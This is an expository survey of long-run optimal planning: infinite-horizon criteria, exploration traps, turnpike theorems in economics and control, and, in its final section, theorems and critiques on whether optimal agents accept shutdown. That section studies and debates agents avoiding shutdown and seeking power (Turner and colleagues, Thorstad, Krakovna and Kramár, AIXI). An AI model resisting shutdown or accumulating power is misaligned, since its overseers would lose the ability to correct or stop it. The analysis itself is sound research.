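The criterion can't always rank two plans. Suppose one plan earns a steady 1 per step and another earns the repeating rewards 2, 0, 0, 2. The second plan's running total is ahead by 1, then level, then behind by 1, then level again. This cycle repeats forever, so neither plan overtakes the other. For the growing button, pressing later always overtakes pressing earlier, so the criterion ranks all the pressing times but none is best.

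### Binding oneself

An agent that plans to press at step 1,000 also has to keep to the plan when that step arrives, even though waiting one more step will still look better.

Arntzenius and colleagues tell a story about a man in Purgatory who can earn two days in Heaven by first spending one day in Hell. He considers a day in Heaven as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. At the end of that day he gets the same offer again, with the earlier days in Heaven still owed to him. He accepts every time and stays in Hell forever. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

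Considering the later choices isn't always enough. In the puzzle "Satan's Apple", Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one by one, at ever shorter intervals. She may eat whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. In Meacham's version, the pieces have utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion has a utility of −10.

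Suppose Eve knows that taking or refusing one piece won't affect what she does about the others. If she will take only finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled. If she will take infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway. Either way, she gains by taking each piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0.

If Eve could bind herself at the start to take the first ten pieces and no more, she would receive about 0.999 and stay in the Garden. Binding would let her carry out a good plan, but there would still be no best plan, because binding herself to eleven pieces would be slightly better.

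The commitment must be almost perfect. If, despite her resolution, Eve had an independent 1 in 10 million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many. Arntzenius and colleagues credit this point to Jamie Dreier.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself is perfectly rational even though she knows she is heading for expulsion. They attribute her trouble to her inability to bind herself, not to a faulty theory of choice. Meacham disagrees, arguing that a theory's bad results count against it even if they arise only for agents that can't bind themselves. The two sides disagree about what we should call rational, but they agree that each choice can be best on its own terms while the whole sequence is disastrous.

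### How far ahead to look

Hutter (2007) faces a similar problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* when choosing an ideal agent's *horizon*, the number of future steps it takes into account. If the designer knows that the agent will live for m steps, the agent can maximize total reward over those steps, but the designer usually doesn't know. A constant discount factor γ avoids the need for a fixed lifetime, but it introduces an equally arbitrary timescale of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

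An agent's horizon could also grow with its age. Hutter observes that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. Discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k have a similar effect. At step 100, half the remaining weight lies in the next 100 steps, and at step 1,000, half lies in the next 1,000.

An infinite horizon removes the need to choose a timescale, but it can make an agent postpone reward forever. In Hutter's example, s consecutive days of work earn s² days of holiday. Each working day gives a reward of 0 and each day of holiday gives 1.

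An agent that lives for 110 days does best by working for 10 days and then taking 100 days off. Alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would give it only 72 days off. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, it should work for 100 days and take the remaining 10,000 off. The ideal first stretch of work grows with the lifetime. In the limit of these plans, the agent works every day forever and receives a total reward of 0.

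A much better endless plan exists. The agent could work one day and take one off, then work two and take four off, then work three and take nine off, and so on. After ten rounds it has spent 87.5% of its days on holiday, and after a hundred rounds 98.5%. Its average reward approaches 1, the highest possible. The plan never settles into a repeating cycle, because each round is longer than the last. The problem therefore comes from building an endless plan out of the opening moves of ever longer finite plans.

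Hutter developed his theory for AIXI, an idealized agent that starts out ignorant of its environment and considers every environment that a computer program could generate. He notes that an agent with perfect knowledge of this job would fail in the same way, so the need to learn doesn't cause the failure. He suspects, but doesn't prove, that an infinite horizon would work when effects are less spread out in time.

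### Agents that have to learn

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to explore, so it can't be expected to act optimally from the start. Lattimore and Hutter ask only that it eventually do as well as possible from its current situation. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment under consideration, the gap between its value and the best value still available shrinks to zero, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time it spends on them shrinks to zero.

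Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a program could generate. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5, "down" gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" three times in a row, because doing so gives up too much discounted reward.

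A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on three consecutive choices of "down" unlock a reward of 1 for every later "down". Unlocking it is worth 7.29, compared with 5 for always choosing "up". The agent has seen the same history in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never discovers this reward. Because it has to stop exploring to be optimal in the first environment, it can't also be optimal in the second.

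Weak optimality is possible with a constant discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that usually follows the first model on its list that fits everything it has seen. It also acts at random in bursts that become rarer and slowly get longer. No ordinary program could carry out this policy. No deterministic program can be even weakly optimal, because some environment contains a copy of the program and rewards only the actions it doesn't take.

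With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), even weak optimality is impossible, because as the horizon grows, a burst of exploration that starts at step t may need to last another t steps to reveal anything. An agent that repeats such bursts forever spends too large a share of its time on them.

An agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality by exploring at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t still explores infinitely often. It explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion, so the reward it loses per step by exploring approaches zero. Their agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It is strongly asymptotically optimal even in environments with chance events, provided it doesn't become ever more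 farsighted as it ages.

### Why exploration leads into traps

Much research on reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from every mistake. When that assumption is false, exploring forever is dangerous. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

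The proof assumes that the agent can't obtain nearly maximal reward forever. It then proceeds in two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only finitely often, although it keeps getting the chance. In another possible environment, everything so far would have been the same, but trying once more would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this possibility. It must therefore try every computable course of action, for any finite number of steps, again and again.
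2. If some course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, repeated attempts will eventually do so. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that opportunities for destruction may still arise on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. Cohen and colleagues say that existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption about maximal reward.

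None of this counts against the agent under the definition of asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent only with what is still possible, even if its own earlier actions ruled out something better. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that leads itself into an inescapable "hell" is then acting optimally, because no other policy could do better from there.

A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first, with an even chance of starting to give 1 at some unknown step.

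At the start, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the uncertain action already gives 1. Trying it once and sticking with it if it gives 1 is worth the same as a steady 0.5875 per step, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the action will never give 1 is now 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most about 0.455 per step, so the agent accepts 0.5 per step and never tries again.

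If the action in fact starts giving the better reward at step 1,000, the agent will never collect it. The agent is still optimal given its beliefs, but it isn't asymptotically optimal. A learning agent can therefore meet the first standard while settling for a mediocre reward, but to meet the second it must keep exploring until something destroys or disables it.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn enough from the result, and otherwise follows the plan it considers best. In the long run its performance at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, an approximate version of Mentee outperformed both its mediocre mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor doesn't have to be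 highly skilled, but it must be trustworthy enough to avoid disaster when it explores. If the mentor wouldn't try a better course of action, Mentee may never discover it.

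## Long-run optimal paths in economics and control theory

Economists studied where optimal plans end up decades before anyone defined MDPs. In their models, the agent was usually a nation, the state was its capital stock, and the action was how much to consume. Capital can take infinitely many values, so the argument that a finite MDP must eventually cycle doesn't apply. Many optimal paths still settle down, but for different reasons.

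### Ramsey's Bliss

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. More capital allows more consumption or more leisure, but only up to a point. Ramsey used the term *Bliss* for the highest rate of enjoyment that capital can provide, after subtracting the burden of work. In some economies a finite amount of capital is enough to reach Bliss, which makes it a satiable goal. In others, enjoyment keeps rising towards a limit it never reaches, as can happen with a bounded utility function.

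Ramsey refused to discount later enjoyments, a practice he called "ethically indefensible". Total enjoyment over an endless future is then infinite, which is the difficulty that the overtaking criterion also addresses. Ramsey avoided it by adding up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of Bliss. This total is finite for a nation that approaches Bliss quickly enough and infinite for one that stays below it, so the nation must save enough to reach Bliss or approach it. Saving faster brings Bliss closer but leaves less to enjoy now. The best compromise satisfies

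rate of saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − present rate of utility

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple argument for this rule. In Ramsey's example, a family has an income of £500 a year. Spending £200 gives it a utility of 3, Bliss gives it 8, and spending an extra pound adds about 1/60. If the family saves the other £300, spending one more pound delays its whole approach to Bliss by 1/300 of a year, which reduces its utility by (8 − 3)/300 = 1/60. The gain and the loss are equal, so £300 is the right amount to save. Ramsey remarked that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

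A nation that reaches Bliss stops adding to its capital, but its people generally still have to work to produce what they consume, so the nation stays in that state only by continuing to act.

Ramsey also considered a person who lives for a fixed time and wants to leave a certain sum to heirs. If the life is long enough, this person first saves and later spends part of the savings.

Ramsey also examined what happens if people discount the future. If the interest rate stays above the discount rate, they still save until they reach Bliss. If it stays below, they run down their capital, borrow, and let consumption fall towards the barest subsistence. If the interest rate falls as capital accumulates, saving can stop once the two rates are equal, possibly well short of Bliss.

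Ramsey's paper attracted little interest at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that the Great Depression soon made unemployment the urgent problem, while Ramsey had assumed full employment so he could study the long run.

### Getting on the turnpike

In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow considered an economy that must move from one mix of capital goods to another over a long period. One mix lets all the stocks grow together at the highest possible rate. They compared the best plan to a journey by *turnpike*, an American toll motorway. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, quote their description: "It is exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads." On a long journey it is faster to drive to the turnpike, even if it is out of the way, and leave it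 near the destination.

For example, suppose an economy's present mix of capital grows by 2% a year and the best mix by 3%, and each conversion between them destroys 5% of the capital. If the economy must end with its original mix, it has to convert twice. The faster growth makes up for both losses after about ten and a half years, so over a shorter period the economy should keep its present mix.

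The turnpike in this example is a constant mix of growing stocks. In most later work it is a steady state, a state that can be held. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2012) gives a standard version of the theorem. For any margin, there is a time T₀ such that, over any period of at least 2T₀, the optimal path stays within that margin of the steady state except during the first T₀ and the last T₀. Making the period longer therefore lengthens only the middle part.

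Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate the three parts with a fishery. The density of fish, x, changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the rate of fishing, between 0 and 5. The manager minimizes the total of x + 2u − 2xu over a fixed period, where 2xu represents the value of the catch. The best steady state has a fish density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25.

If the fish density starts at 0.5, the manager doesn't fish until it reaches 2.75, which takes about 0.48 units of time. If it starts at 4.5, the manager fishes at the maximum rate until it falls to 2.75. In both cases the manager then holds the density steady for most of the period. For the last 0.23 units the manager fishes at the maximum rate, and the density falls to about 1.68, because fish left at the end add nothing to the objective. So an agent with a deadline may hold a state for a very long time and still leave it just before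 the deadline.

### The exponential turnpike theorem

Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a precise version for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The state changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is a list of n numbers that describes the state and u is a list of numbers that describes the agent's controls. The matrix A says how the state changes by itself, and B says how the controls affect it. The agent must go from state x₀ to state x₁ in time T and minimizes the total over that time of

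(x − x_d)ᵀQ(x − x_d) + (u − u_d)ᵀU(u − u_d)

The agent's targets are x_d for the state and u_d for the controls. The matrices Q and U set the weights on departures from these targets, and any departure is penalized.

The corresponding *static problem* ignores time. It asks for the state and controls with the lowest cost among those that keep the state constant, so that Ax + Bu = 0. Let x̄ and ū be its solution. There is also a variable λ, the *costate*, which measures how a small change in the state would affect the remaining cost, and it has a value λ̄ in the static problem. Writing x(t), u(t) and λ(t) for the optimal path, the theorem says that

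‖x(t) − x̄‖ + ‖u(t) − ū‖ + ‖λ(t) − λ̄‖ ≤ C (‖x₀ − x̄‖ + ‖x₁ − x̄‖) (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

The double bars stand for distance. C and ν are positive constants that depend on the four matrices but not on T, x₀ or x₁. The inequality holds whenever T exceeds some minimum. The first exponential shrinks as time passes, and the second is tiny until the end is near. In the middle both are close to zero, so the state, the controls and the costate are all close to their static values.

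The proof uses the equations that every optimal path must satisfy. These describe how the state and the costate change together, and the static solution is the one point at which neither changes. Deviations from that point follow

d/dt (x − x̄, λ − λ̄) = M (x − x̄, λ − λ̄)

where M is a matrix built from A, B, Q and U. Trélat and Zuazua show that M has n modes that shrink exponentially, n that grow exponentially, and none that merely oscillate. The static solution is therefore a *saddle point*. Paths approach it in some directions and move away from it in others, like water flowing over a mountain pass.

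An optimal path over a long period must start with only a tiny amount of the growing modes, because otherwise they would carry it far past its destination. By the end, the shrinking modes have almost entirely decayed. The path therefore approaches the saddle point along the shrinking directions, stays near it for a long time, and leaves along the growing ones.

### A settled agent that never rests

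The simplest case has one state variable and one control:

dx/dt = −x + u, with running cost (x − 1)² + u²

The agent wants x to be 1, but x falls back towards 0 unless the agent keeps applying a control u, which is penalized. Holding x constant requires u = x, so the static problem is to minimize the penalty (x − 1)² + x². The minimum is at x = u = 1/2, where the penalty is 1/2 per unit of time. Holding x at 1 or leaving it at 0 would give a penalty of 1 per unit of time.

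In this case u = λ on an optimal path, and the equations are dx/dt = −x + λ and dλ/dt = x + λ − 1. The matrix M has rows (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and eigenvalues √2 and −√2. The agent therefore approaches its resting point at the rate √2, closing about three-quarters of the remaining gap in each unit of time. The table shows the optimal path for an agent that starts at 0 and must be back at 0 after 10 units.

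| Time | State x | Effort u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.71 |

The total cost is about 5.71, compared with 10 for doing nothing. In the middle of the period, the agent is at rest in the theorem's sense because its state is almost constant. It is also working steadily, and x would start to fall at once if it stopped.

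The agent also never reaches its preferred state, x = 1. If the penalty on effort were k·u² instead of u², the agent would settle at x = 1/(1 + k), which is 0.99 when k is 0.01 and 0.1 when k is 9. An observer who assumed that agents settle in their preferred state would therefore misjudge this agent's goal.

Suppose instead that x stays wherever the agent leaves it, so that dx/dt = u. The agent then settles near x = 1 with almost no effort. Its preferences are the same as before, but its environment no longer reverses the changes it makes to x.

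### Convexity, controllability and dissipativity

The theorem depends on *controllability*, which means the agent can steer the system from any state to any other. An agent in an absorbing state can't move towards a better one, however long it has.

*Convexity* explains why the agent holds a state instead of cycling. A cost is convex if the cost at the average of several points is never more than the average of their costs. Any cycle ends in the state where it began, so the state's average rate of change is zero. If the dynamics are linear, the average state and average control therefore form a steady state. By convexity, holding that steady state costs no more than going round the cycle. Kolokoltsov and Yang note that the classical proofs of turnpike theorems depend critically on convexity.

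Trélat and Zuazua also describe a more general condition, *strict dissipativity*, which we can see at work in the example. Its running cost can be rewritten as

(x − 1)² + u² = 1/2 + dx/dt + (x − 1/2)² + (u − 1/2)²

Over the whole period, the first term on the right adds up to T/2 and the second to x(T) − x(0). Neither depends on the route, so the agent can influence only the last two terms, which add up its squared distance from the turnpike. For the path in the table, these two terms total only about 0.71, and a longer period would hardly change this. Each unit of time spent more than 0.1 from the turnpike adds at least 0.01 to that total, so the agent can spend at most 71 units that far away, even if the period lasts a million, and it actually spends about 3.

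In general, a problem is strictly dissipative if some function of the state can serve as x does here. A path may do better than the turnpike for a while, but only by using up a stored quantity, and any time away from the turnpike adds a loss that the path can't recover. The condition also covers some problems in which the controls are at their limits, where the saddle-point proof fails. It guarantees only that the time spent away from the turnpike is bounded, which is weaker than the exponential theorem. Trélat and Zuazua add that the condition is difficult, if not impossible, to check across the whole state space in practical problems.

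### Turnpikes that move

Without convexity, the best long-run behaviour may be to keep moving. In an example by Trélat and Zuazua, the state is a point in a plane that circles the origin if the agent does nothing. The cost is zero while the point moves around a circle of radius 3 without effort from the agent. Off the circle, the cost can be zero only at a single point, at distance 1 from the origin, and staying there takes effort, which has a cost. The static problem has exactly one solution, close to the origin, with a cost of 1/2 per unit of time.

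Over 100 units of time, a path that starts near the origin, stays near this steady state and ends near the origin has a total cost of about 52.4. The best path has a total cost of about 45.7. It moves out to the circle, goes round it for most of the period with almost no effort, and comes back at the end. Nearly all of its cost comes from moving out and back, so staying near the steady state would have a lower cost over a much shorter period. The dynamics are linear, but the averaging argument fails because the average of the circle is its centre, where the cost is 1.

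The circle is a *periodic turnpike*, the continuous counterpart of the best cycle in a finite MDP. Trélat and Zuazua note that such turnpikes are common in biology, where many processes are periodic. They also describe a system whose free movement stays within a ring-shaped region and fills almost all of it without ever repeating. If the cost is zero throughout the region, the optimal path spends most of its time there and behaves chaotically, even though the agent doesn't discount the future.

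In other problems only some of the variables settle. A runner who wants to finish 1,500 metres quickly without wasting energy keeps an almost constant speed between the start and the finish, while their position keeps changing. A spacecraft that changes orbit with as little fuel as possible typically fires its engine briefly, coasts for a long time, which is the turnpike phase, and fires the engine again. While it coasts, its position changes without any action, whereas the agent that keeps x at 1/2 has to act to stay in place.

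### Why an impatient agent may stay in a worse place

Nonlinear problems can have several resting points, each better than anything nearby. If the agent doesn't discount and can reach any state from any other, it moves to the best one over a long enough period, because the saving eventually exceeds the cost of getting there. Over a short period it may not. In one of Trélat and Zuazua's examples, an agent starts near a resting point that costs about 8.7 per unit of time, while another costs about 0.9. The agent stays near the worse point if the period is shorter than about 2.3 units, but moves to the better one if the period is slightly longer.

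Discounting can make an agent stay forever. Grüne and Krügel (2021), in *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control*, study an agent that can move up to 0.75 along a line at each step. Its cost in position x is

x⁴ − x³/4 − 7x²/4

This cost function has a local minimum of about −0.59 at x = −0.85 and a lower one of about −1.00 at x = 1.03. Between them is a hump, with a cost of 0 at x = 0. Moving from the first minimum to the second takes three steps and then lowers the cost by 0.42 at every later step. But the agent has to stop near the top of the hump on the way, which makes the cost of that step about 0.57 higher than staying put. Crossing isn't worth it for an agent with a discount factor γ of up to about 0.67, so it stays at the worse minimum, while more patient agents cross.

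An agent that starts on the far side of the hump settles at the better minimum even if it is impatient. So two agents with the same goal and discount factor can settle in different places because they started in different places. Grüne and Krügel credit A. K. Skiba (1978) and Dechert and Nishimura (1983) with the pioneering work on this effect in economics.

A large enough penalty on movement may keep such an agent from going to either minimum. Grüne and Krügel add a penalty proportional to the length of each move and find that, when the penalty is large and γ is no more than about 0.95, the agent stays close to where it started. We can then infer very little about its preferences from its position.

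Impatience can also lead an agent away from a good resting point. In another example, the state x doubles at each step unless the agent applies a correction u. The cost per step is −x²/2 + u², and x must stay between −1 and 1. Staying at 0 has zero cost. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, the agent brings the state back to 0. With γ = 0.59, it puts off most of the correction, and a state that starts at 0.004 drifts to 1. The agent then holds it there, at a cost of 1/2 per step forever, because returning to 0 would require a large immediate correction.

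Even when there is only one resting point, its location can depend on how much the agent discounts the future. The agent that settles at x = 1/2 without discounting settles at x = 1/(2 + ρ) with discount rate ρ, which is 1/3 when ρ = 1. A less patient agent makes less effort because effort lowers its payoff now, while the higher x it produces comes later.

### Optimal cycles and chaos

For growth models with suitably concave utility, Kolokoltsov and Yang report two kinds of turnpike theorem with discounting. In the first, the optimal path converges to a steady state if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. In the second, the path eventually stays within a small distance of a steady state, and a smaller distance requires a γ closer to 1. Neither kind rules out other behaviour when γ is lower.

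In *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (1986), Boldrin and Montrucchio proved that any twice-differentiable rule for turning this period's capital into next period's is optimal for some growth problem with a small enough γ, and they showed how to construct that problem. One such rule is x → 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. Starting from 0.300, it gives 0.04 after ten steps, but starting from 0.301 it gives 0.62. Although nothing in its world is random, a perfectly informed optimal agent that followed this rule would be almost impossible to predict for long.

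The construction works backwards from behaviour to utility, as does the one that makes any policy optimal. Boldrin and Montrucchio's result is more surprising because they keep the concave utility of standard growth models, which normally leads to steady paths. The averaging argument fails because discounting gives more weight to the earlier points of a cycle. The weighted average of this period's capital therefore differs from that of next period's, so the average plan isn't a steady state. As γ approaches 1, the weights become nearly equal.

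Researchers have worked out exactly how impatient an agent must be for some patterns. Cycles of period three are especially important, because a continuous rule for a single variable that has one also has cycles of every other length. Early examples had a γ of about 0.36, and economists had shown that γ couldn't exceed 0.5478. In 1996 Tapan Mitra and, independently, Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano found the exact limit:

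γ < ((√5 − 1)/2)² ≈ 0.382

We can see where this number comes from in a model with one capital stock and strictly concave utility:

1. Each stock on the cycle has a price, which is the value of a little more capital, and higher stocks have lower prices. For any two stocks, multiply the difference in stock by the difference in price, ignoring signs.
2. If the path is optimal, this product grows by a factor of less than 1/γ when both stocks move on by one step.
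3. Call the product s² for the low and middle stocks and t² for the middle and high stocks. For the low and high stocks it is then at least (s + t)².
4. Suppose the cycle runs from low to middle to high and back to low. One step takes the low and middle stocks to the middle and high ones, so t² < s²/γ. The next takes those to the high and low ones, so (s + t)² < t²/γ.
5. The first inequality gives s/t > √γ, and the second gives s/t + 1 < 1/√γ. Together they require γ + √γ < 1, which is the limit above. A cycle in the opposite order gives the same result.

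The same reasoning sets no limit on cycles of period two, because the two stocks only change places and their product stays the same.

In *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020) start from the 1996 result and find necessary and sufficient conditions for three-period cycles in a particular two-sector economy. Whether such a cycle occurs depends on the productivity of labour and the rate at which capital wears out, as well as on impatience.

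Whether a discount factor of 0.382 is extreme depends on the length of a period. If each period is a year, the discount rate is about 160% a year, which few planners would defend. If each period is a generation of 25 years, the rate is less than 4% a year.

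## Whether optimal agents accept shutdown

The turnpike theorems don't cover shutdown, which is normally an absorbing state. An optimal agent accepts shutdown only if no available alternative is worth more than staying off forever. Moving the zero point of reward can change the result of this comparison in either direction, as it did for the robot with three destinations. Nobody knows what reward functions future agents will have, so some researchers have asked how often shutdown would be optimal across many possible reward functions.

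### Swapping rewards between states

Turner and colleagues answer this by swapping rewards between states. If an agent that maximizes average reward does best by switching itself off, they swap the off state's reward with the lower reward of another state the agent can reach and stay in, such as the robot's dock. The agent can then get at the dock what it could previously get only by switching off, and switching off gives it less. So each reward function that favours shutdown has a partner that favours something else.

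The more end states an agent can reach, the less likely shutdown is to be the best one. Suppose an agent can reach 100 states where it can stay indefinitely, including the off state, and no cycle has a higher mean reward than the best of them. If the rewards of these states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for 1% of reward functions.

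The same is true of each of the other 99 states. A robot that could idle in any of 99 places would choose a particular one for only 1% of reward functions. The result therefore means that optimal agents tend not to settle in a particular state. It doesn't rule out settling, and in this example every optimal agent settles in some state.

Turner and colleagues point out that a robot may still pass through the corner on its way elsewhere, but no agent can leave the off state, because it is absorbing. An agent that shouldn't end up in the off state must therefore never enter it.

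The general theorem, Theorem 6.13, also covers cycles and random worlds. It uses *recurrent state distributions*, which give the long-run share of time an agent spends in each state. Holding the dock gives a share of 1 to the dock, and patrolling gives 1/2 to each post. Let D and D′ be two sets of these distributions that the agent can bring about. D *contains a copy* of D′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every distribution in D′ into one in D. The theorem applies when D contains a copy of D′ and the distributions in both sets share no states with any distribution outside them that could be the single best one. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements then have an optimal distribution only in D as have one only in D′.

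For example, a corridor leads left to one room and right to two others. Each room has ten places where a robot can stop, and stopping at the best of them is at least as good as moving in any cycle. The right side contains a copy of the left side plus ten more places. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, going right is best for two-thirds of reward functions.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state that the agent can stay in forever. If the agent can also stay in another state forever, then for most reward functions it does at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the first. With a third such state, the tendency is strict. Turner and colleagues use the corollary to show that an optimal Pac-Man player tends not to walk into a ghost, even though most of the reward functions they count don't resemble the game's score.

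The corollary applies to agents that maximize average reward, and an impatient agent may behave differently. Suppose the off switch is one step away and the other 99 end states lie beyond a corridor. An agent with a discount factor near 0 compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, so it switches off for half of all reward functions. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that covers every discount factor, but it requires one action's entire set of future paths to contain a copy of the other's, and they describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

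They also connect these results to power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best plan from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer control. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to hold forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

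An action that leads to greater power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small example world, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This is possible because an action can lead to high reward under a few reward functions but be a detour under most.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't claim to have proved that superintelligent machines will seek power. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The theorems also count every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

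### From counting to predicting

Thorstad doesn't dispute the theorems, but argues that at most they suggest that an agent with harmful goals would resist attempts to stop it. They don't show whether agents will have such goals. An agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from being able to act later, and under the definition it seeks power when it protects that ability.

He also describes a way to reverse the count. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and there are 99 other end states, the same assumption of independent rewards implies that the agent goes to Dreamland under about 91% of reward functions.

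If adding dream states makes an agent accept shutdown, designers have an easy fix for resistance to shutdown. If it doesn't, the likely reason is that the agent would value all the dream states about equally, so 1,000 of them count for no more than one. In that case, we can't infer how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown from the number of end states alone. Thorstad's example shows how much the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Treating rewards as independent is reasonable only if the states differ in ways that matter to the agent.

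Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. To predict an agent's behaviour, we would need to know which values its training is likely to produce.

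Thorstad draws on Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options. Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, such as by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a drive to make the agent's own survival as likely as possible. The philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts that power is useful for many goals, but notes that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. He expects the usefulness of power to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

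In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) try to connect the count to training. They consider an agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never visited in training. They assume that training determines what the agent has learned about familiar states but not its rewards in new ones.

Suppose the agent has learned a reward function that makes shutdown best. In the model, shutdown gives a reward r once, while the agent can return to some other state repeatedly and get a reward q each time. If rewards are positive, shutdown can be best only if r is greater than q, so swapping the two rewards makes the other state better than shutdown. The agent encountered neither state in training, so the new reward function fits the training equally well. Among reward functions that fit the training, the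 share that favours shutdown shrinks as the number of unfamiliar states the agent can revisit grows.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, a system with experience of shutdown requests may recognize a new one. This is a strong objection to applying the theorem to systems that generalize well, but how well a given system generalizes to shutdown is an empirical question. The theorem does show that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown elsewhere.

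### Death in universal agents

For the idealized agents that Martin, Everitt and Hutter study, the value of death doesn't come from a distribution over reward functions but is always 0. Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its environment exactly:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent doesn't take an action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some action has a value other than zero.
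- If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

Death is the best possible outcome for an agent if rewards range from −1 to 0, and the worst if they range from 0 to 1. Even when death is the worst outcome, an optimal agent may risk it for a large enough reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives 2, but half the time the environment ends before the agent receives it. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for successive steps, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Taking the risk would be optimal if its reward were above 3.

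AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can never observe its own death, so its experience can only make its surroundings look safer. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, one that it can't die and the other that it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. After it survives 20 steps, the probability it assigns to the second hypothesis falls to about 11%, and after 50 steps to about 0.5%.

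Martin and colleagues prove that, whatever the true risk, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero along the path it follows. They conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal, because it can still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, if it always stays away from a cliff, it learns nothing about what would happen if it jumped.

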